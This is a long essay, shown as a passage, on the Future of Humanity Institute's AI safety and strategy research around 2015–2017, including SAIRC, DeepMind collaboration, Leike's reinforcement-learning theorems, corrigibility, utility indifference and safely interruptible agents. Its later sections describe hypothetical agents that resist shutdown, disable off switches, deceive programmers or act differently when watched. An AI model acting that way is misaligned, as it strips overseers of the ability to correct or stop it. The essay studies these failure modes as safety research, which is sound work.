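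For FHI, the Leverhulme Centre was another source of money and colleagues. Bostrom said in the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) that the funding would let FHI "significantly further scale up" its own research. The Oxford branch can't have been large, because Ó hÉigeartaigh expected about ten new research posts in all and CSER later said that five would be in Cambridge, leaving about five for the other three universities and any further partners.

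The Leverhulme Centre mattered more to Cambridge's side of SAIRC than to Oxford's. In December 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that CSER would be hiring an AI policy researcher in the spring. By the following summer, CSER said only that it might recruit someone to work on AI strategy or forecast AI milestones, if it could find a suitable candidate. Meanwhile, the Leverhulme Centre was preparing to fill posts in AI policy and technical safety. Cambridge was therefore building up its AI policy research in the Leverhulme Centre, which had its own director and a much longer grant than SAIRC.

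### Was it really a centre?

On paper, SAIRC had most of what a research centre has, including a director and a logo. The logo appears on a news page from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), *US IARPA Director Jason Matheny visits*, near the announcement of Leike's and Brundage's appointments. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Miles Brundage* describes him as a fellow of SAIRC at FHI. Outsiders also took SAIRC to be a separate organisation; a University of New South Wales web page, for example, lists it alongside FHI and CSER.

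SAIRC had little of its own beyond what belonged to the two institutes. It was mainly a grant that paid for people at FHI and for meetings between FHI and CSER, whose staff already knew each other well. The advertised fellows worked at FHI, and none of the papers FHI reported in 2016 had an author from Cambridge. CSER was supposed to be half of SAIRC, but in the summer of 2016 it described SAIRC as an outside partner, listing AI strategy among its priorities for the coming year "in collaboration with the Strategic AI Research Centre".

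The meetings did bring in people who worked at neither institute. The best example is a February 2017 workshop on the misuse of AI, which FHI organised with CSER and the Leverhulme Centre. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017) says over 30 experts from different disciplines came. The report that followed a year later had authors from both Oxford and Cambridge. This was much closer to what the applicants had described in 2015 than anything on the 2016 list.

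FHI and CSER also worked together outside SAIRC. In November 2016 they hosted a workshop on coming developments in biological engineering, and that year FHI's Eric Drexler helped lead another at Cambridge on building things atom by atom. In 2021 Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh, representing the two institutes, responded jointly to the British government's National AI Strategy. The institutes would probably have cooperated on AI without FLI's money, though less often and with fewer people.

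### From SAIRC to the Governance of AI Program

FHI's strategy work expanded beyond SAIRC through a research group on the global politics of AI, which Flynn and Dafoe founded while Dafoe was an assistant professor at Yale. The mostly volunteer group studied how governments might compete or cooperate over AI. In 2017 Dafoe took a year's leave to work at FHI. In its third-quarter update, the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) reported that he was organising its strategy team with Flynn and writing a research agenda.

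By then the name was falling out of use. FHI's update for the first three months of 2017 still referred to SAIRC's work on AI policy, but its next two updates did not. Around the end of the year, an FHI newsletter listed Dafoe as co-director of the Governance of AI Program (GovAI). FLI's later article on Kumar's page names Bostrom as the other co-director and describes GovAI as the main research programme to have "evolved from" SAIRC. That description fits FHI's people and subjects, but Cambridge did not help run GovAI, and Open Philanthropy had joined FLI in funding FHI's strategy work.

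The applicants had promised policies in 2015, but in the same article, from about 2018, Jade Leung of GovAI said that the team did not yet have "sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near term". She said that much of the work still consisted of framing the questions.

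## Whom did FHI hire for technical safety, and how did it work with DeepMind?

FHI's strategy researchers were still framing their questions, but its technical researchers faced a more basic objection from many people who built AI systems, who doubted that AI safety had any science in it. In *Artificial intelligence*, a *Financial Times* profile of Bostrom, Thornhill (2016) reported that some AI experts thought him alarmist, since a thinking machine was still several breakthroughs away. An Oxford academic who had worked with Bostrom called runaway superintelligence "a second half of the 21st century problem". Bostrom replied that the control problem might be hard but soluble if people started early and applied enough mathematical talent.

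According to Sandberg, FHI's researchers answered the doubters by attending AI conferences and publishing there, though they were also interested in the problems for their own sake. In 2016 they took part in four of the field's main conferences. Publishing at such conferences was a good way to show that the subject had technical content, because reviewers had no particular reason to share FHI's view of the future. It did less to answer people who thought superintelligence was too remote to study, since a reviewer can accept a theorem about learning agents without believing that such agents will ever be dangerous.

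### A small group that relied on interns

Of the three people who did most of this work, Stuart Armstrong had been at FHI longest. He looked for ways to make a powerful system safe without first giving it the right values. One was to isolate the system and use it only as an "oracle" that answers questions. Another was "reduced impact" AI, which has little effect on the world but is still useful to people. In a talk in June 2016 he added a third, a system with preferences only about its own virtual world. Each approach avoids having to write down what people care about, but a system that can do no harm may also be of little use. Armstrong was still working on oracles and low-impact designs in 2017, and had begun a paper with Jan Leike on how machines could learn human values.

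Owain Evans ran FHI's internship programme in AI safety and machine learning. In 2016 FHI hosted three research interns, Daniel Filan, David Abel and Fiona Furnari, and David Krueger was an outside consultant. Abel and Krueger each wrote a paper with Evans that year. Abel's was on human supervision of learning agents, and Krueger's was on agents that must give something up to see their rewards. Filan co-wrote Evans's online textbook on modelling how agents make decisions. In 2017 Girish Sastry and William Saunders, who had joined as interns that spring, wrote the team's main paper with Evans and Andreas Stuhlmüller. Another intern, Clare Lyle, came to work on AI strategy with Miles Brundage and was helping Evans by the autumn.

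Interns gave FHI machine-learning skills that it could hardly have afforded otherwise. Thornhill put the salary of a postdoctoral AI specialist in Silicon Valley at about $400,000 a year, when FHI's total spending was about £1m a year. But interns left soon after learning how the group worked.

Leike came to FHI from the Australian National University, where he had done his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning. When he left for DeepMind, Business Insider reported that the company had hired him for its AI safety group along with Pedro Ortega and Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI. He was no longer a full-time researcher at FHI, but he remained an associate while working at DeepMind.

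### Drexler's alternative to the single agent

Eric Drexler, best known as a pioneer of nanotechnology, joined FHI in 2011. He doubted that anyone needed to build the kind of goal-seeking agent in Bostrom's argument to get most of the benefits of advanced AI.

In 2016 Drexler was developing what FHI called an "R&D-automation model" of how AI might improve itself safely. AI research consists of many separate tasks, such as proposing a design, writing the code and running the tests. Developers can automate these one at a time. Better tools help them build better tools, so progress is self-reinforcing, much as I. J. Good had imagined, but no single system has to rewrite itself or make plans for the world. Drexler presented the model to several research groups in the San Francisco Bay Area.

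According to FHI, by mid-2017 Drexler was working on a publication that would recast AI safety around "AI services, structured systems, and path-dependencies". A service in this sense is a system that does a limited job on request, such as translating a document. Path dependence means that early choices about how to build AI affect what developers can easily build later. Drexler was also working with others on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a machine-learning system fail.

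Drexler's full report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, came out in 2019. Sandberg considers it influential and thinks it anticipated many developments that came with large language models. If Drexler was right, much of the danger Bostrom described comes from a design that people could choose not to build. But they may want to build it, because an agent that can pursue a goal for a week without instructions saves its owner the work of combining separate services. A company that refuses to sell such an agent may also lose customers to a competitor that does.

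### Weekly meetings with DeepMind

By the end of 2016, researchers from FHI and DeepMind were meeting every week. They also held a monthly seminar on technical AI safety, alternating between Oxford and London, where each side reported on recent work. At one seminar, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind presented his research on models of agents, and Evans led a discussion of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a proposal from Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley that treats a robot and a person as partners in a game. Both try to maximize the person's reward, but only the person knows what produces it, so the robot has to learn from what the person does.

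The collaboration also produced papers. Orseau wrote one with Armstrong on how people could interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to avoid interruption, and another with Leike and two others on how agents learn in unfamiliar environments. In 2017 Armstrong was working on further projects with DeepMind researchers, and Toby Ord was continuing to collaborate with the company on AI safety. That autumn, the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) reported that Drexler had joined a series of seminars with DeepMind and would present his work on AI services there before the end of the year.

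Working with DeepMind let FHI's researchers try out their ideas on people who were building some of the most capable AI systems in the world. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, about a decade earlier than many had predicted. The effect on DeepMind is less clear. FHI's reports describe talks, joint papers and continuing projects, but no change in how the company trained or tested its systems. DeepMind did set up a safety group and recruit from FHI, which suggests that it took the subject seriously, but it might have done so without the weekly meetings.

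### A week in Oxford and three in Berkeley

FHI's other main technical partner was the Californian group MIRI. Bostrom, Ord, Daniel Dewey and Berkeley's Paul Christiano had already attended a workshop that FHI hosted with MIRI to develop a technical agenda for AI safety. In May 2016, the two institutes held a week-long workshop on the control problem, where their researchers discussed how to make advanced machine-learning systems pursue what people value, and how important AI was compared with other existential risks.

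FHI and MIRI then held a 22-day colloquium at MIRI's offices in Berkeley, from 27 May to 17 June. According to MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)*, talks began on Wednesday or later each week and were followed by a workshop, while Mondays and Tuesdays were mostly free for people to work together. The first week was about transparency, or how people can understand what an AI system is doing. The second was about how to make systems fail in ways that people can notice and correct. The third was about how to specify a system's goals, and the fourth was about how agents should reason about one another.

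More than 50 people from 25 institutions attended, with about 15 present on a typical day, according to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016). Russell gave the opening talk. The other speakers included Tom Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and Francesca Rossi, who led the organisation behind another of the field's main conferences. Their presence shows that MIRI and FHI could attract established researchers, but it is weaker evidence about doubters, because the organisers wanted to bring together scientists who already cared about safety.

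The workshop on specifying preferences drew the most interest. The colloquium's most concrete product was a set of test environments for OpenAI's Gym, a collection of simulated tasks for testing reinforcement learning agents. Evans, Armstrong and Krueger helped develop these environments, some of which tested whether people could safely interrupt an agent. They were useful because any machine-learning researcher could work on a safety problem in this form, whatever they thought of superintelligence. Participants told MIRI that the event needed more structure, and MIRI planned to make later ones shorter and more focused.

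### Thompson sampling in an unknown world

In June 2016, Leike won the Best Student Paper award at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence for *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016). FHI's review of the year listed that paper and another that he presented there, but both grew out of his doctoral work in Australia. The prize-winning paper gives Leike's affiliation as the Australian National University, and none of his co-authors was at FHI. FHI's direct contribution to it was one example, which Leike worked out with Armstrong.

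The paper is about an agent that does not know what kind of world it is in. Most reinforcement learning theory makes this easier by assuming that the agent can see everything relevant and can always return to where it started. Leike and colleagues dropped both assumptions and required only that the true environment be on a list, possibly infinite, of environments the agent considers possible. The agent gives each one a starting probability, called a prior, and updates these probabilities as it gains experience.

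A Bayes-optimal agent chooses whatever action has the highest expected reward given its current probabilities. If it starts out wrongly believing that an action is disastrous, it may never try the action and so never discover the mistake.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, avoids this by adding chance. The agent repeats three steps:

1. It picks one environment at random, with likelier environments having a greater chance of selection.
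2. It works out the best policy for that environment.
3. It follows that policy for a while, then picks again.

"A while" means the agent's effective horizon, a period long enough to include nearly all the future reward that counts toward its objective. This period is finite because the agent discounts later rewards.

Leike and colleagues proved that this agent is asymptotically optimal. Let V\*(t) be the discounted future reward that the best possible policy would earn from time t onwards in the true environment, and V(t) what the agent's own policy would earn. The agent is asymptotically optimal "in mean" if the expected gap between them shrinks to nothing, whichever environment on the list is the true one:

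E[V\*(t) − V(t)] → 0 as t → ∞

The proof depends on the agent sometimes following the best policy for each environment it still finds plausible, and so learning what that policy leads to. Eventually the plausible environments make nearly the same predictions about one another's best policies. Suppose the agent has picked environment B when the true one is A. A's best policy would earn about as much in B as it does in A. B's best policy earns at least that much in B, and it earns about as much in A as in B. So by following B's best policy, the agent does almost as well in A as it could.

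The guarantee has large gaps. It gives no estimate of how long learning takes, and it allows the agent to keep making serious mistakes forever, provided they become rarer. The example that Leike developed with Armstrong was meant to show the second gap. In effect, the agent has a steady income but knows that a locked door might open one day and lead to something better. It has to keep going back to try the door, and it loses some income on each trip.

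Learning can be expensive as well. Suppose a slot machine has 101 levers. The first always pays 99p, one of the others pays £1, and the rest pay nothing. Over 100 pulls, someone who sticks to the first lever earns only £1 less than a player who knew the best lever from the start. Thompson sampling keeps trying the other levers until it finds the best one, which takes about 50 pulls on average and costs about £50.

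The most important gap for safety concerns traps, which are mistakes the agent cannot recover from. Once an agent is in a trap, every action is equally bad, so whatever it does counts as optimal. Leike and colleagues also point out that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it leads to high reward. They proved that the agent's average loss per step falls to zero, but only for environments that always let it recover from mistakes. In his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike explains that no such guarantee is possible without a condition of this kind. An existential catastrophe is a trap by definition, so an asymptotically optimal agent could still be extremely dangerous. The theorem does make the problem precise, because it shows that learning everything can conflict with staying safe while learning.

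### How much exploration is enough?

Leike wrote his third theoretical paper of the year at FHI. *Exploration Potential* (Leike, 2016) proposed a way to measure how much an agent still has to find out. A common measure is information gain, or how much the agent learns about its surroundings, but some of that information is useless. For example, given three slot machines with average payouts of 0.6, 0.5 and −1, an agent that seeks only information will keep playing the third long after it is clear that the machine loses money.

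Exploration potential counts only ignorance that could affect the agent's choices. For each environment ν that it still considers possible, the agent takes the best policy for ν and compares what that policy would earn in ν with its own current estimate of what the policy would earn. It then averages the differences, using its current probabilities w(ν) as weights:

EP = Σ w(ν) × |value of ν's best policy in ν − agent's estimate for that policy|

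If an agent's exploration potential falls to zero, the agent can stop exploring and act optimally in the long run by following the policy it currently rates highest. Conversely, if every environment has a single, clearly best policy, an agent that learns to act optimally in all of them must bring its exploration potential to zero.

Leike tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with four levers. His agent always chose the action expected to reduce its exploration potential most. After 10,000 steps, it did better than one standard method but worse than Thompson sampling. Leike did not expect the agent to earn good rewards in more complex environments, and he left open whether his definition of exploration potential was the right one. The measure also shares a weakness with asymptotic optimality, which is that an agent may have to enter a trap to find out what is there.

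### Agents that have to predict each other

The other paper Leike presented in June 2016, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016), deals with a puzzle that arises when several learning agents share a world. It gives no FHI affiliation. Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein worked at MIRI, and a MIRI newsletter that the Future of Life Institute (2016) republished lists the paper among MIRI's own research.

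Each agent needs to predict what the others will do. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayes-optimal players of a repeated game will come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own policy. Their condition, called the "grain of truth", was that each player starts by giving some probability, however small, to the policies the others are actually following. This is hard to meet because if Alice and Bob are each working out a best response to the other, Alice's list of possible policies for Bob has to include policies as sophisticated as her own.

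It can work in very simple cases. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose they play repeatedly, and each believes the other will cooperate until some unknown date, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best response to this belief is another policy of the same kind, so both players have a grain of truth. But if they also consider "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last move, the best response may be a policy that neither had considered.

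Leike and colleagues avoided the circularity by using a reflective oracle, which MIRI researchers had introduced the year before. It is an imaginary machine that answers questions of the form "Will this program output 1 with a probability greater than p?" The oracle has to be correct whenever the true probability is above or below p, but it may answer either way if the probability is exactly p. Programs may consult the oracle about themselves, so a program could ask whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0 and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids a paradox by answering this question at random, with equal chances. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, so neither answer is wrong.

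With such an oracle, an agent can consider every environment that a program with access to the oracle could produce, including environments that contain other agents like itself. Such a program can also work out the best action by asking the oracle which of two actions is worth more. The best responses are therefore among the possibilities the agents consider, so each agent has its grain of truth.

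This is not enough if the agents don't know what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues give the example of matching pennies, in which the first player wins if two coins match and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the first player keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. The first wins two rounds in three, and either could win every round by adapting to the other. But if each begins with a strong belief that any change of policy will bring zero reward forever, neither will experiment, and they will never reach an equilibrium. Agents that use Thompson sampling do experiment, and Leike and colleagues proved that such agents become ever more likely to be playing near-best responses to one another.

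They called their solution "purely theoretical". A computer can approximate a reflective oracle, but nobody can tell how long it must run before its answers are close to correct. An equilibrium can also be a bad outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma example, the players may end up cooperating forever or defecting forever. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that advanced AI systems would cooperate with one another or with people.

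In its review of 2016, FHI said prematurely that the paper had resolved a long-standing open problem in game theory. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) explain in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the 2016 paper had concentrated on unknown games and Thompson sampling, while Kalai and Lehrer had asked about Bayes-optimal players. The 2016 paper therefore "did not fully correctly formulate or prove a solution" to their problem. The new paper, which Leike and Taylor co-wrote, supplies the missing solution using the same central idea, the reflective oracle.

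## How can a learning agent be kept from learning to avoid interruption?

Leike's agents try to learn everything about their surroundings that could affect their reward. People who train a robot may want it not to learn from their interruptions, even though these could affect its reward. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong worked out which learning agents will ignore interruptions in this way and how to change some of those that won't.

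"Safely Interruptible Agents" begins with the example of a warehouse robot. The robot can stay inside and sort boxes for a reward of 0.6, or go out and carry a box in for a reward of 1, because its owners care more about the boxes outside. But it rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns an average of 0.5, less than sorting. These interruptions teach the robot to stay inside, even though its owners set the rewards correctly and still want the boxes brought in.

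A robot that stays indoors is only wasteful, but an agent with more options might learn to disable the button that stops it. The Future of Humanity Institute gave two more examples when it announced the paper. Engineers testing a Mars rover on Earth may switch it off and carry it back whenever it strays out of bounds, but nobody will be on Mars to do this. The makers of an automated delivery vehicle may not fully trust it, so they don't want it to learn to behave differently when someone is watching.

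*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a short online note, gives an example in which the obvious remedy of deleting every training episode where someone intervened backfires. Ignoring discounting, option B is worth 1/2, while option A is worth only 1/3 on average because it sometimes leads to a bad state, where a human always steps in. If the trainers delete those episodes, only A's good outcomes remain, and A appears to be worth 2/3. The agent then switches to A and ends up in the bad state more often.

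### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

This is part of a larger problem. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. Armstrong was one of the four authors, and the other three worked at MIRI. They set out four minimum requirements for a corrigible system:

- It tolerates, and preferably helps with, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
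- It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as an off switch, if they break, or at least reports the damage.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, so any new system it builds must be corrigible too.

An agent that simply maximizes a fixed goal will usually fail, since, as Bostrom argued, it has reasons to preserve itself and its goal.

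Soares and colleagues rejected two simple solutions. The first is to penalize the agent for deceiving people or blocking the button. The agent would still have an incentive to mislead its programmers, so it would search for ways to do so that their definition of deception did not cover. Soares and colleagues compared the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. The second solution is to leave the agent uncertain about its goal, so that it has a reason to learn from people. But an agent that is instructed to maximize people's inner satisfaction, and is unsure what satisfies them, might study whether opiates or stimulants work better and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

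They then simplified the problem to a single shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. It should shut down if they press the button and otherwise pursue its normal goal. Suppose the programmers offer a fixed reward for shutting down on command. If the reward is too small, the agent can gain by preventing them from pressing the button, perhaps by deceiving them. If it is too large, the agent can gain by getting them to press it, and might do something harmful to alarm them.

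### Paying an agent to be indifferent

Armstrong (2010) had suggested a way round this dilemma five years earlier, in *Utility indifference*. He imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint of betrayal. A sufficiently clever AI would take control of the explosives or the person before doing anything suspicious. But it would have no reason to do this if it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding.

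To arrange this, the designers alter the AI's utility function, the rule it uses to score outcomes. They pick a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, to decide whether the explosives go off, and adjust the scores so that the AI does equally well on average whichever way the event turns out. They need access to the utility function but don't have to understand it. They also don't have to make the AI falsely believe that the explosives will never go off, which might affect the rest of its reasoning unpredictably.

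Soares and colleagues applied a version of this to the shutdown button. If nobody presses it, the agent's utility is its normal one, U_N. If somebody does, its utility is U_S, which rewards shutting down, plus a correction f:

f = E[U_N if nobody presses] − E[U_S if somebody presses]

Here E is the expected value given the agent's first action. For example, if the agent expects 10 from carrying on and 3 from shutting down, the correction is 7, so it expects 10 either way. It therefore won't give up any value to prevent or cause the button press. Once somebody has pressed the button, the agent can't change the correction, so its best choice is to shut down.

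The method fails in two ways. Suppose the agent is writing software to run heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machinery obey the button would take slightly more work. The agent won't do the extra work, because the correction makes up for whatever it would lose under U_S if the machinery kept running after the button was pressed. An indifferent agent also has no reason to preserve the button, and might take it apart for raw materials.

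In the other failure, the agent has a reason to press its own shutdown button. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it only watches. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, and the expected utility "if nobody presses" rises to 10. The correction gives the agent that 10 even when the coin lands tails, so it builds the arm. Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody yet had a solution even to this small part of the corrigibility problem. They added that "shut down" is hard to define for an agent in the middle of constructing a building, since stopping all its machinery at once could endanger people nearby.

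Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) extended the method to agents whose values their makers want to change. Armstrong gives the example of an agent that can either bake one cake or kill three people. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that only cakes have value and a 50% chance that only deaths do. By its current values, three deaths are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it expects its programmers to say that only cakes have value, asking them will lead to one cake, worth 1, so it prefers not to ask.

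Armstrong's remedy is to compensate the agent when it switches from an old utility function, u, to a new one, v:

new utility = v − E(v if it switches) + E(u if it does not)

The agent receives what it would have expected under its old values and gives up what it can expect under its new ones, so it gains nothing by causing or preventing the switch.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) illustrates this with a robot at a concert. The robot starts at the entrance, where it is supposed to give wristbands to guests who look old enough to drink. Later it works at the bar, where it earns a reward for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. If it plans for the whole evening, it gives everyone a wristband, because this earns it an average of 0.99 per guest instead of about 0.50. A correction to its reward when it moves to the bar cancels what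 it stands to gain from selling drinks, so its only incentive at the entrance is to judge guests' ages well.

With this indifference, the agent will sacrifice anything it is going to value later for the slightest gain now. The method also requires a new calculation each time of the reward the agent would have received. Orseau and Armstrong call such compensation "compensatory rewards" and describe it as a first attempt. It dealt with the bias from a single interruption, but people training a robot may have to interrupt it repeatedly, for example every time it rains.

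### An interruption as a forced change of policy

Orseau and Armstrong therefore left the reward unchanged. MIRI explained when the paper came out that the earlier work tried to make agents indifferent to changes in their goals, while this paper deals with changes in their policies. Armstrong (2016) makes the same distinction in *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents*, calling corrigibility "safe value change" and interruptibility "safe policy change". His definition of corrigibility is narrower than the one he co-wrote the year before, which also required the agent to give some active help.

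In the warehouse, a human shuts the robot down after it sets out to carry a box, and the robot treats the human as part of the task, just like the rain. Orseau and Armstrong instead interrupt the robot by overriding its choice of action. When it rains, a signal makes the robot follow a different policy, such as walking back inside. The robot then records that it went out and chose to come back. It doesn't learn that carrying boxes fails half the time, because on rainy days it never tried to carry one.

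An interruption scheme has three parts:

- The **initiation function**, I, takes everything the agent has done and observed so far and gives a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the situation calls for an interruption. It might be 1 when a robot reaches the edge of a cliff, or when an authorised operator sends a signal.
- The **bound**, θ, is also between 0 and 1, and limits how likely the agent is to obey. It can change over time.
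- The **interruption policy**, πᴵᴺᵀ, is what the agent does when it obeys. It might step back from the cliff or stop moving.

Together they turn the agent's own policy π, which Orseau and Armstrong call the base policy, into an interruptible one. The probability that the agent takes action a is:

θ·I·πᴵᴺᵀ(a) + (1 − θ·I)·π(a)

For example, if an operator sends the signal (I = 1) and θ is 0.9, the agent follows the interruption policy nine times in ten and its own policy otherwise. The bound is the chance that the agent obeys the signal once it is sent, not how often people send it. The designers choose this bound as part of the agent.

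The bound has to stay below 1 while the agent is learning, which means the agent sometimes ignores its operator. If a robot always obeyed, and the interruption policy near a cliff was always to step back, the robot would never try anything else there and could never learn which action was best. The bound also has to rise towards 1, because otherwise the off switch would keep failing.

Orseau and Armstrong give two schedules for θ that let the agent explore enough. The first sets θ = 1 − c/√n for a state the agent has visited n times, and the second sets θ = 1 − c/log t after t steps in total, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. If c is 1, θ reaches 0.99 after 10,000 visits to the state under the first schedule and after about 10⁴³ steps under the second. A small c makes the agent more obedient from the start, but the agent then explores less in the places where people interrupt it and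 takes longer to learn.

### What counts as safe

Any agent that follows this formula is interruptible. Whether it is safely interruptible depends on what its base policy becomes as it learns. Orseau and Armstrong's test is to imagine, at each time t, that the interruptions stop for good. From that point on, they compare what the agent's base policy would earn with what the best possible policy would earn. The agent passes if the gap disappears in the long run:

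V(best policy from t) − V(base policy from t) → 0 as t → ∞

As in Leike's work, V is the discounted future reward. Both policies start from the situation the interrupted agent has reached, because it may already have made irreversible mistakes. The agent has to pass for every initiation function and interruption policy, but the designers may choose a θ for each case, provided it rises to 1.

The definition has a strong version, which requires the gap to shrink to zero, and a weak version, which requires only the gap's average over time to do so. Under the weak version, the agent may keep making large mistakes as long as they become rare enough.

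### A lasting loss of 0.2

Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state example to show that an agent can fail this test by doing its job too well. The discount γ is 0.5, so each reward counts half as much as one a step earlier. In the first state, action *b* earns 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is, while action *a* earns 1 and takes it to the second state. In the second state, *a* earns 1 again, but an interruption forces the agent to take *b*, which earns nothing there.

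| What the agent does | Value from the first state |
|---|---|
| Always chooses *a*, and nobody ever interrupts it | 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 |
| Always chooses *a*, but obeys interruptions with probability θ of at least 0.5 | at most 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75 |
| Always chooses *b*, and so never reaches the second state | 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + … = 1.8 |

In the middle row, the agent has at best an even chance of earning 1 on its second step. This is worth 0.5 on average, and discounting halves it to 0.25. The last 0.5 is what the agent would earn if nobody interrupted it after that.

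Since 1.8 is more than 1.75, an agent that maximizes the reward it actually gets will always choose *b* and never be interrupted again, much as the robot learns to stay in the warehouse. But if the interruptions stopped, the best policy would be worth 2 and this one only 1.8. The gap of 0.2 never shrinks, so the agent isn't safely interruptible even in the weak sense. An agent that always chooses *a* is safely interruptible but earns less, so passing the test sometimes requires an agent to give up reward it could have earned by avoiding interruption.

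### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

A real agent doesn't start out knowing the best policy, so it has to learn one while people are interrupting it. Orseau and Armstrong examined two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep a table in which each entry Q(s, a) estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. Both usually choose the action with the highest entry but occasionally pick one at random to explore.

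Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′. It then moves the entry for a in s part of the way towards a new estimate. In Q-learning, the rule is:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, ·)]

The learning rate α controls how far the entry moves, and "max" picks the highest entry for the new state. In Sarsa, the rule is:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·Q(s′, a′)]

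Here a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it can learn the best behaviour while following another. It values the new state by the best action available there, even if the agent then does something else. Sarsa is on-policy, so it learns the value of the behaviour it is following, including the effect of interruptions.

In the two-state example, when an interruption forces a Q-learning agent to take *b* in the second state, the agent correctly learns that *b* is a poor choice there. Its estimate for *a* in that state doesn't change, and it uses that estimate to judge whether the second state is worth visiting. In the first state it ends up valuing *a* at 2 and *b* at 1.9 (a reward of 0.9 now, followed by the best policy), so it chooses *a*.

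A Sarsa agent values the second state by the action it takes on arrival, which is nearly always the forced *b* as θ approaches 1. In the limit, its estimate for *a* in the first state is at most 1.5, because *a* earns 1 immediately, nothing on the next step and at most 0.5 after that. Staying in the first state is worth at least 1.8, so the agent learns to avoid the second.

The proof for Q-learning is short because most of it was already known. The table converges to the true values of the best policy if there are finitely many states, the agent can always get from any one to any other, rewards are bounded and the learning rate falls at a suitable pace. This holds whatever policy produced the data, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Orseau and Armstrong only had to show that an interrupted agent can still explore this much, and their schedules for θ ensure that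 it can. If the agent's random choices also become rarer over time, its base policy approaches the best one, and it is safely interruptible in the strong sense.

The result also depends on how the agent records an interruption. If the robot's records show that it tried to carry a box and was shut down with no reward, as in the original warehouse example, even Q-learning will teach it to stay indoors. Designers therefore need both a suitable algorithm and a way to make the interruption count as the agent's own action.

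Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa with a small change to its update. In their version, Safe-Sarsa, a′ is an action drawn from the agent's base policy instead of the action the agent actually takes next, which an interruption may have changed. The table converges to the values that ordinary Sarsa would reach without interruptions, so Safe-Sarsa is also safely interruptible in the strong sense.

This repair turns out to be a compensatory reward in another form. Armstrong and O'Rourke calculated how much an agent would need in compensation when something overrides its next action. For Q-learning the answer is zero, because the overridden action doesn't appear in the rule. For Sarsa it is:

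α·γ·[Q(s′, action it would have chosen) − Q(s′, action it was made to take)]

Adding this compensation to the ordinary Sarsa update replaces the forced action with the one the agent would have chosen, as Safe-Sarsa does. The agent can calculate the compensation from its own table of action values, so it doesn't need a separate forecast of the reward it would have received without the interruption.

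In these algorithms, whether an agent learns to avoid interruption depends on whether the forced action enters its estimate of what the next state is worth. Safe-Sarsa is safe even though it learns the value of its own base policy and doesn't look for the best action in each state. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed more generally that the distinction between on-policy and off-policy methods does not predict which algorithms will ignore interference, since one on-policy form of Sarsa ends up with the same behaviour as Q-learning.

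### An ideal agent that does not resist

These guarantees for Q-learning and Sarsa hold only in a small world that the agent can explore repeatedly. Orseau and Armstrong also asked whether a far more capable agent could be safely interruptible, because Omohundro and Bostrom had argued that a superintelligent agent might resist being shut down.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" considers agents that can learn to act well in any environment that a computer program could produce. The best-known is AIXI, an idealized Bayes-optimal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI is unsuitable here because, like other Bayes-optimal agents, it may never explore enough to discover that it is wrong.

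They turned instead to an agent that Hutter and Tor Lattimore had described in 2011. It is designed for deterministic environments, in which the agent's actions completely determine what it will observe. The agent has a fixed list of all the environments it considers possible, and it does three things:

1. It finds the first environment on the list that fits everything it has seen.
2. It follows the best policy for that environment.
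3. From time to time it acts at random for a while, which may produce an observation that rules the environment out.

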